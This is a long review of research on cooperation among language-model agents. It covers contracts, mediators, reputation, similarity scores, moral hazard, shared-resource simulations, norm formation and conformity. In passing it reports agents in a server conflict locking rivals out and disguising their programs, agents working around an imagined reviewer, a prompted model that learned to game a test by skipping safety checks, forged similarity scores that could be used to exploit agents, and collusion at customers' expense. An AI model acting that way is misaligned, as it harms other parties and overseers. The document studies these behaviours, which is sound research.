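Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2.5. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and defecting earns 1. The contract makes cooperating better whatever the partner does, and any payment above 2 would have the same effect.

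Suppose the players have a mediator instead. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, because the mediator prevents the partner from exploiting a player that delegates, and it earns 2 more if the partner also delegates. But a player whose partner defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so two defectors have no immediate reason to change. The contract gives them one only after both have agreed to sign it.

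### What the mechanisms achieved

The table rescales average earnings so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues report the averages. The scores for individual games apply the same scale to their published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
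| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

All four mechanisms helped on average while the models and their instructions stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the environment affects cooperation. The evidence for social pressure is weaker, because reputation, the mechanism closest to what Anthropic called for, raised the average least.

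The ranking also depends on the game. Contracts and mediators did equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Much of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game, where an agent that retaliates against one free rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of this game, even when they would meet the same partners again.

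The researchers also tested a stag hunt, in which the best outcome gives each player a payoff of 5, and the order of the mechanisms was almost reversed. Agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. A short record of past hunts can remove doubt about what the partner will do, while a contract adds a negotiation that weaker models may handle badly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still failed to hunt the stag reliably under contracts, although they did so under every other mechanism.

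Payoffs can be divided unfairly even when the average is high. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between repeats, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes too nice under contracts. A user whose agent signs bad contracts could end up worse off under a mechanism that benefits the group.

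Some of the remaining failures were due to incompetence. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". It scored 0.24 with mediators, while the four strongest models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. Capability therefore seems to help once the rules make cooperation advantageous, because the more capable models interpret the rules correctly and act on them.

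### Why a fuller record did not help

In the simpler form of reputation, an agent saw its partner's recent games. The fuller form also showed how the partner's former partners had behaved, how their partners had behaved, and so on. In theory, this should help agents tell punishment from cheating. Suppose B defects against C because C cheated somebody earlier. An agent that sees only B's record may think B is a cheat and defect against it, but one that also sees C's record can recognise that B was punishing C.

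In practice the fuller record scored lower. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can turn their rules into a good decision. A contract sets out the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the problem to whether to delegate. Under a reputation system, the agent must interpret a long record and predict what a stranger will do, and extra detail may become clutter. The agents' reasoning fits this explanation. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

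However, the evidence that fuller records do harm is weak. Much of the gap comes from the trust game, where agents scored 0.67 with the simpler record and 0.43 with the fuller one. Agents did slightly better with the fuller record in two variants of the prisoner's dilemma, one in which they saw two rounds instead of three (0.54 against 0.49) and one in which the chance of another round was 90 per cent (0.41 against 0.32). The safer conclusion is that the extra information brought no clear benefit.

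A worse problem is that agents did little to reward good behaviour. When a partner had defected in the previous round, they defected against it 80 to 100 per cent of the time, as a reputation system requires. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Only agents in their first round lacked a record, so this may partly reflect a decline in cooperation as play went on. If the pattern holds more generally, an agent would do better to start again under a new name than to build a good reputation.

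Tewolde also points out that the agents had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. Each judged the records alone, so one could treat a defection as fair punishment while another treated it as cheating. The low scores do not rule out better results from a system that published a shared standard.

### What happens when successful models spread

The averages assume that all six models are equally common. In a real market, users would switch to the models that earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of selection in which a type's share of the population grows when it earns more than the others, but the types themselves do not learn or change.

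In the version the researchers used, each step multiplies a model's share by *e* raised to the power of a tenth of its payoff, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100 per cent. If two models each start with half of the population, and the first earns 3 points and the second earns 1, the first model's share rises to 55 per cent after one step. Payoffs then change because every model meets the successful one more often. The researchers ran 1,000 steps.

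| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the score fell. With a mechanism, reliable cooperators did best and the score rose to almost 1. In one contract simulation, Qwen3-30B fell from second most successful model to second least successful, because it profited from weak partners and did well only while there were some to exploit.

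These simulations only partly support Anthropic's appeal to evolution. Competition encouraged cooperation where the rules already rewarded it, but elsewhere it removed the cooperators. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the loss of models that had trouble following the rules. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, because an agent's earnings there depend on the whole changing group rather than one set of partners.

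Selection among six fixed models is also a mild test. Tewolde and colleagues have not shown that the mechanisms would withstand an agent trained to exploit them, for example by proposing contracts with hidden disadvantages.

### Telling agents that they are alike

Binmore dismisses the argument that similar agents should cooperate even when they play a game only once. That argument rests on *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent treats its own decision as evidence of what a similar partner will do, even though its choice does not cause the partner's.

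Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *b* and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates can expect 3*b*, while one that defects gets 1 either way. On this reasoning, the agent should cooperate if *b* is above one third. In *CoopEval*'s version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 instead of 3, which raises the threshold to one half.

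Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for their similarity to their partner, and collected ten decisions from each model at each score. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of decisions when the score was 80 per cent, and it stopped cooperating at higher scores.

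In their written reasoning, the models referred mainly to their own payoffs and rarely to the total for both players, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to gain by it. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. More capable agents might therefore cooperate more with their own copies, whether or not they cooperate with strangers. Similarity had a considerably weaker effect in the public goods game, where several partners had to be similar at once.

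Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more when the score was higher, even when the researchers told them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the random score but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 per cent. Three models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. Anyone who can forge such a score could therefore persuade an agent to cooperate and then exploit that agent.

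Similarity scores based on the models' real behaviour gave uneven results. When Kundu and colleagues compared answers to moral dilemmas, the scores were high and the agents earned 0.73 on *CoopEval*'s scale. When they compared answers to very hard academic questions, the agents earned only 0.02. This rose to 0.62 when the models judged each other's similarity from their answers and explanations, because they considered themselves alike even when their answers differed.

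Kundu and colleagues place the better versions of this mechanism just above mediators in the *CoopEval* ranking, but they tested real scores only in the prisoner's dilemma and compared the results with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediators scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so a score of 0.73 would rank below both. The two studies also used different models, so any ranking is rough.

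### Effort that nobody can see

In *CoopEval*, every choice has a known effect on the payoffs, so a contract can penalize a player that defects. At work, an agent may skip a safety check without the others knowing. Economists call this *moral hazard*, where an agent chooses how much effort to make and others share the consequences but cannot observe the choice.

The economist Bengt Holmström showed why dividing the group's earnings often fails to solve this problem. Suppose each of two agents can do a check that costs it 0.6 and adds 1 to the group's earnings. If both do it, the group earns 2 at a total cost of 1.2. But if they split the earnings equally, each agent gets only 0.5 from its own check, so it does better by skipping it. For the check to be worthwhile to both, each would need more than 60% of the earnings, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

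An outsider who sees only the total could fine both agents 0.2 whenever the total falls below 2. If both do the check, each earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An agent that skips it alone earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it does better by doing the check. However, the partner that did the check pays the same fine, and if each expects the other to skip it, neither gains by doing it. A designer who can see who did the check can fine only the agent that skipped it.

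Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how models respond when helping requires a sacrifice and the benefit goes partly to others. Two agents each chose from several options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner could find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of 0.35. The partner could then post an anonymous warning.

In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the tested agent's help decided whether the team succeeded. Success was worth 1 in total, and the tested agent received a set share of it. With a fee of 0.10, helping cost the agent 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, so it gained from helping only if its share was above 0.45, though the team gained whatever the share.

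OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly. It never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of the decisions in which helping left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46 per cent. All three correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff, so the difference did not come from how well they understood the payoffs. Some of the Claude models' written explanations acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

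These results fit the view that a model's training affects cooperation separately from its ability to reason about payoffs. But helpfulness also varied with the task. When agents had to complete the whole game with a real partner, Fable 5 found out the partner's unsafe option in 56 per cent of cases when this was free and in 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15. Its teams failed at every fee. Sol, which had looked more selfish in the scripted version, succeeded every time at the standard fee of 0.10, where cooperation was worthwhile. Malenfant varied the payoffs in these tests but not whether others could see who had helped, so the tests do not measure how much monitoring would improve behaviour.

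Another of Malenfant's experiments shows why designers should not judge hidden effort by results alone. He used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, and rewarded instructions that scored well in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the share of cases in which agents paid to investigate fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When he removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero.

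### What a designer would need

In Anthropic's server conflict, a fair draw or an appeal to a human would have been better for each of the three agents than fighting. To make the agents keep to such an outcome, the server's operators would need several things that a simple game provides automatically.

Reputation does not deter an agent that can lock out its rivals and then return under a new name. Agents in the server conflict also disguised their programs as each other's. To track reputations there, the operators would need something like the signatures on OpenAI's message board, and would have to stop agents from creating new keys.

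Contracts need clear definitions and a way to collect payment. Operators can tell from a server log who removed whose access, but they can't as easily tell whether a program that slowed a rival's work was sabotage or a mistake. Tewolde and colleagues also note that players often cannot transfer what they value. A fine in points would do little to deter an agent whose only goal is to finish its task. The operators could deduct computing time instead, but the user would bear that loss, so the user should agree to the contract beforehand.

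A mediator must control the action it takes on the agents' behalf. In the server conflict, it could hold the only right to change the shared codebase and ask a human to choose a language once all three agents had delegated to it. If the agents kept administrator rights, any of them could ignore the mediator and change the code directly. Repetition is simpler to set up, but an agent locked out permanently cannot retaliate in the next round.

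These tools would also help agents collude. The theorem applies to cartels because the low price that competition produces is an equilibrium, and the sellers all prefer a high fixed price. In the simulated drinks market, undercutting the agreed price gained a seller $38.10 on the first day. A contract with a $40 fine would have more than offset that gain and kept the price high at the customers' expense. People outside the group therefore need some way to object to an agreement before operators enforce it.

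Tewolde recognises this danger and wants future tests to record who benefits and who loses. He also stresses that *CoopEval* tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so the ranking might change with a different voting procedure or a clearer reputation system. He proposes that designers publish a *mechanism card*, based on the reports that AI companies issue with new models. The card would list the mechanism's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, the version the designers tested and the safety failures they saw.

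## Tests of communication, norms and punishment by peers

Social pressure relies only on what agents tell each other, what they know of one another's conduct, and the penalties they are willing to impose at a loss to themselves. It lacks the backing of a contract, where somebody collects the payment, or of a mediator, which controls the move.

### One word before the hunt

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested it by having four different models, all now old (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), play a stag hunt together. Without communication, none of them hunted the stag. When each could send a single word, they hunted it 48.3 per cent of the time.

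A stag hunt can require far more trust with four hunters than with two. In the earlier example, where a stag was worth twice as much as a hare, a hunter had to think its one partner was more likely than not to join. Suppose instead that the stag takes all four hunters, and that each of the other three joins independently with probability *p*. All three join with probability *p*³, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.79. The other three can give a hunter that much confidence by each saying they will join.

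In a stag hunt, an announcement of "stag" is believable because nobody gains by lying. A hunter who intends to catch a hare gets 1 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to announce "stag". In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains if its partner cooperates, so it would promise to cooperate just as an honest player would, and the promise gives the partner no information.

Talk did not always increase stag hunting. When the four players were two pairs from the same model families, they hunted the stag 52.2 per cent of the time without messages and 50.0 per cent with the one-word channel. Their average earnings still rose from 17.9 to 30.0 and stopped varying between games, so the messages apparently helped them match their choices.

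Madmoun and Lahlou also tried the channel in a four-player public goods game with punishment, using two multipliers for the common pot.

| Multiplier | Contributions without → with talk | Average earnings without → with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% → 71% | 184.4 → 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 55% → 100% | 457.9 → 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, the agents contributed more after talking but earned less. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled goodwill became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4.0, all of them contributed and earnings rose. But in a four-player game, that multiplier returns one token to a player for each token they contribute, so holding back gains nothing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

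### Five agents and a lake

The best-known test of longer conversations is GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), in which five copies of a model fish the same lake for up to 12 months. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fish never recover.

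Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave in the lake grow back to 100. If each takes 12, they leave 40 tons, which grow to 80. After the second month, 20 tons are left, which grow to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake.

The researchers ran each model five times in this setting and five times in each of two equivalent ones, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The table lists the models that kept a resource alive for the full year in at least one run.

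| Model | Runs lasting 12 months (of 15) | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |

The eight weaker models in the main comparison survived less than two months on average. More capable models clearly did better as a group, though much of the difference was probably due to competence. In a test where models chose a catch alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time, and scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time.

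Removing conversation between the agents increased overuse by 22 per cent in the four models with the best survival rates. The agents mostly used conversation to agree on limits. An automated classifier, which agreed with a human reader 72 per cent of the time, put only about 1 per cent of their remarks in the category that includes excuses and punishment. Conversation therefore reduced overuse with very little open social pressure.

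Piatti and colleagues then had agents consider a question from moral philosophy, what would happen if everybody did the same. They gave each agent a note saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. Groups survived about four months longer on average. But the note also included the sustainable limit, which many of the models couldn't work out for themselves. A fairer test would give one group the limit and another the moral question without the number.

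In one variation, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. With the newcomer, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. If the researchers again ran 15, that is a fall from eight runs to five, which could be chance. The fall in average catch, from 66 to 35 tons per agent, is stronger evidence that talk did not fully restrain the newcomer.

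These models are long out of date, so their scores are of historical interest. Later researchers have changed the design. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim commons, and cites separate studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among language models. Researchers have also changed what the agents know. GovSim gave them the resource's growth rule, and similar puzzles may have appeared in a model's training data.

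### Norms that agents make themselves

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents also fish a lake, but nobody tells them how their effort affects long-run results. They see how others are doing and can give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group votes on which one to adopt. A run ends when an agent starves from catching too little, when the fish run out, or after 50 rounds.

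Some groups started with altruistic norms such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", some with selfish ones such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and some with a mixture. The researchers also varied how fast the fish grew back. A stock of *R* fish in a lake that can hold *K* grows by *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*) each round, and growth is largest when the lake is half full. If *K* were 100, at most 5 fish would grow back each round in the harsh lake (*r* = 0.2) and at most 15 in the rich one (*r* = 0.6).

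In the harsh lake, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started out altruistic, while smaller ones collapsed early whatever their starting norm. In the rich lake, the smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes caught so little that a member starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds.

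With ten runs per condition, some of these patterns are weak. In the harsh lake, the only statistically clear difference between two models was between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival and the starting norm for 2 per cent.

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design for three of the models. The published averages imply the figure for the full version.

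| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither see peers' results nor vote | 16.2 |
| See peers' results only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a rule only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

Voting on a rule helped most, and groups that started out selfish lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. Information about successful peers seems to have hurt, perhaps because the agent with the largest catch in a month also does the most to empty the lake. A leaderboard of earnings may have the same effect, and may have had it in the imaginary company where agents withheld information.

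The study tested the removal of punishment only with simple programs that follow fixed rules. Their cooperation declined quickly after the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds. The language models could always punish, so the study doesn't show how long their cooperation would have lasted without it.

### Advice from the survivors

Reputation can make helping worthwhile even if no two agents meet twice. Suppose a donor gives up *c* and the recipient gains *b*. If agents help only those with a good record, and know a partner's record with probability *q*, helping is worthwhile when *qb* is greater than *c*. If the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, *q* must be above one half.

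A known weakness of this kind of reputation is that an agent that helps everyone, including cheats, does just as well as one that checks records first. If agents that help everyone replace the ones that check, nobody withholds help from cheats, and cheating becomes an advantage again. To prevent this, agents need a norm that treats refusing to help a cheat as good conduct, which requires the fuller kind of record tested in *CoopEval*.

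*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether models would develop such norms. Twelve copies of one model played 12 rounds of a game in which donors chose how much to give and recipients received twice that amount. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After the 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

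Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little overall. All had the same incentives and saw the same short records, so the differences came from the models. Even Claude's success depended on how much its agents gave in the first generation, which averaged 50 to 54 per cent in the three runs that succeeded and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed.

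Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Claude's average went up, although its agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or a handful of times across all five runs. The possibility of punishment may have kept them generous. The increase may also have been luck, because there were so few runs and their results differed so much.

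Cutting the record from three steps to one made Claude's agents less cooperative, whereas a fuller record brought no clear benefit in *CoopEval*. Unlike the agents in *CoopEval*, Claude's agents had ten generations to work out how to use the records.

### Rival teams

Some theorists think the pressure of competition between groups helped make humans cooperative. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, compared three small models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one kind of tournament, six agents played each other as individuals. In another, two teams of three played only against their rivals. In the combined version, agents played both rivals and teammates. The table gives the share of cooperative moves over five tournaments of each kind.

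| Model | Individuals | Rivals only | Rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and its answers to test questions suggested that it understood the game less well.

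Rivalry between teams may not explain the result, because the instructions changed too. Individuals were told to maximise their own score, while agents in the combined version were told to maximise both their own score and their team's. When teammates both cooperate, the team earns 3 + 3 = 6 points. If one defects, it earns 5, and if both defect, it earns 2. Cooperating with a teammate is therefore always better for the team, even without a rival team. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require a comparison group with the team goal but no opponents.

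### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Penalties and reputations can only work on agents that respond to consequences. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that current models do so reliably. The study tested five models, each from a different developer, chosen because companies might run models like them in large numbers.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability *p*. Each player keeps 20 for certain if all pay an equal share of 20, compared with an expected 40(1 − *p*) if nobody pays. Paying is therefore better for the group if *p* is above one half. If *p* is zero, paying only reduces what players keep.

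Four of the five models paid about 20 at every positive level of risk, from 10 to 100 per cent, while Grok 4.20 usually paid far more. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. The researchers then reworded the prompt neutrally and told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives average payments out of 40.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
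|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The models responded to some incentives. With a stated goal, most of them stopped paying for protection they didn't need, and GPT-5.6 Luna paid much more when the risk was high. Extreme caution could explain why Claude and Gemini paid the same at 10 and 90 per cent risk, but not the payments made at zero risk or those that Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept making after the outcome was settled. Claude, Gemini and Luna could usually say which choice earned more on average at a given risk, but with the original prompt they still paid the same amount.

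Most of the models reacted much more to their partners than to the risk. When they played with scripted partners that gave a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models gave. The level of risk, including its interaction with the partners' behaviour, explained at most 5 per cent. If this holds more widely, raising the chance of catching an offender from 10 to 90 per cent might change agents' behaviour little, while showing them that their peers behave well might have a larger effect.

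A norm of contributing exactly the required amount can also be fragile. Gemini groups contributed exactly the 120 needed and always succeeded. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, took one of the six seats, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that contributed more than the required amount could absorb the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection, with agents copying whoever earned more. In a population of six, the winner was usually Qwen3-235B, because an agent that pays less than the rest of its group earns more than they do. At 90 per cent risk, groups under this selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, so any claim about what evolution favours has to specify whom the agents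 are competing with.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Agents can converge on a convention even when agreement brings no reward. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it all the others' choices, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

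Most models leaned towards the majority. If *m* is the difference between the two camps as a share of the group (0.2 for a 60–40 split), the probability of choosing the more popular option was close to ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the researchers call *β* the majority force. The same formula describes how atoms line up in a magnet. When *β* is 1, an agent facing a 60–40 split joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, which leaves the split roughly unchanged. When *β* is 3.75, it does so 82 per cent of the time, and the majority quickly grows.

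The majority force usually weakened as groups grew, so each model had a group size above which full agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and it tended to rise with scores on a general knowledge test. This supports a link between capability and one simple kind of coordination. The evidence for the largest groups is limited, because GPT-4 Turbo was run only once with 1,000 agents, and the researchers inferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability to agree at that size from its majority force.

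The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that a basic ingredient was in place, but that the results did not show agents could work together on complex tasks. The experiment shows that conventions can form unprompted, but because these agents gave up nothing by agreeing, it does not show that agents would follow a convention that left them worse off.

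### When the majority is wrong

An agent that follows the majority will also follow it into a bad norm. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, on which the models had leanings of their own. The paper added this leaning to the formula as a term *h*, so an agent chooses its preferred option with probability ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))].

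If *β* is 3 and *h* is 0.3, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the option it leans towards 86 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group already holds the other option, *m* is −0.9 and the agent picks its preferred option only 3 per cent of the time. The group then keeps the option it has, even though every member leans towards the other one. With a stronger leaning of *h* = 1, an agent in the same position picks its preferred option 65 per cent of the time, and most of the group switches to it.

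The share of opinion pairs in the range where a group could get stuck like this was more than 60 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. Here "misaligned" means only that a group holds a view against its own leaning, which need not be harmful. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) similarly found that groups choosing between arbitrary words could settle on the one their members initially disliked, though this varied a lot between models.

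Outsiders can also push a group into such a state and then leave. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents could do this, but in this test the newcomers made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group. On another question, 225 newcomers changed the group's view only while they stayed.

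Written advice can entrench a bad norm too. Madmoun and Lahlou had Claude Opus 4.1 write lessons from short games that rewarded defecting, then gave the lessons to agents about to play a longer game with punishment. Those agents earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for agents with no earlier games. Agents that had gone through the same short games but received bland advice instead of the lessons earned 251.1. One agent cited the lessons as its reason for "preemptive defection from Round 1".

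A group of agents that has learned to lock rivals out first could keep that habit in the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar problem, since they all believed in a reviewer that did not exist and worked around it.

### Agents that are already fighting

Neither these experiments nor *CoopEval* nor Anthropic's server experiment applied reputation, exclusion or punishment to agents already in conflict, or counted truces. Such a test may exist, but Anthropic's proposal is not based on one. This is the main gap in the case for using social pressure to end fights. In the closest test, GovSim's greedy newcomer took too much and the other agents could only complain.

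Peer pressure that can keep the peace may not restore it once agents are in conflict. On a server where each agent already thinks the others are saboteurs, a punishment looks like another attack. Even without that suspicion, the Gemini agents in the donor game impoverished themselves by punishing too often. Exclusion is even harder to use, because locking an agent out is both the obvious penalty and the original offence. The other agents would need a way to tell a lockout agreed on by the group from one imposed by a single agent.

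Reputation also depends on repeated interaction, and Anthropic's three agents had only one dispute. A proper test would give agents a series of such conflicts with changing partners. Some groups would see a record of who had locked out whom, others would see the record and could also vote an offender out of the next task, and the rest would have neither. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would again be the best subjects, and the researchers should count lockouts and appeals to the users as well as truces.

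The timing of any drop in lockouts would help explain it. If lockouts fell in the first conflict, before any agent had a record, the agents would be anticipating the consequences. If they fell only later, and only where agents could vote, the groups might just have removed their most aggressive members.

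## Training agents among varied partners

A contract or a mediator influences agents only while they are in the environment that provides it, and the same models may go back to defecting afterwards. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model carries what it has learned into its next task. Training also more closely resembles the evolutionary pressure that Anthropic invokes.

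Some researchers reward agents only for their own success and rely on varied partners to make cooperation pay. Others reward moral conduct directly.

### Learning to play against strangers

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) trained small neural networks to play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. Cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives its partner 2, so each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and its partner loses 1.

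Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. Every program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

Such variety does not by itself favor cooperation. Suppose a program looks only at the agent's last move. Cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and may gain it 2 in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the program's chance of cooperating by more than one half. If the program's probabilities are chosen at random, that is true of one program in eight, and the agent does better to defect against the rest. An agent trained with these programs therefore learns to find out how its partner responds and to adjust.

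The team used two learning methods. The first, a standard one, reinforces moves that bring better results than expected. In the second, the agent forecasts the next 15 rounds after each possible move and multiplies the move's usual probability by *e* raised to the power of 0.01 times the forecast reward, so a 10-point advantage raises the odds of choosing a move by about 10 per cent. The agent then retrains on its new games and repeats the process.

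With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting against each other when the team removed the programs, and also when the programs remained but each agent knew from the start what it was facing.

### From extortion to cooperation

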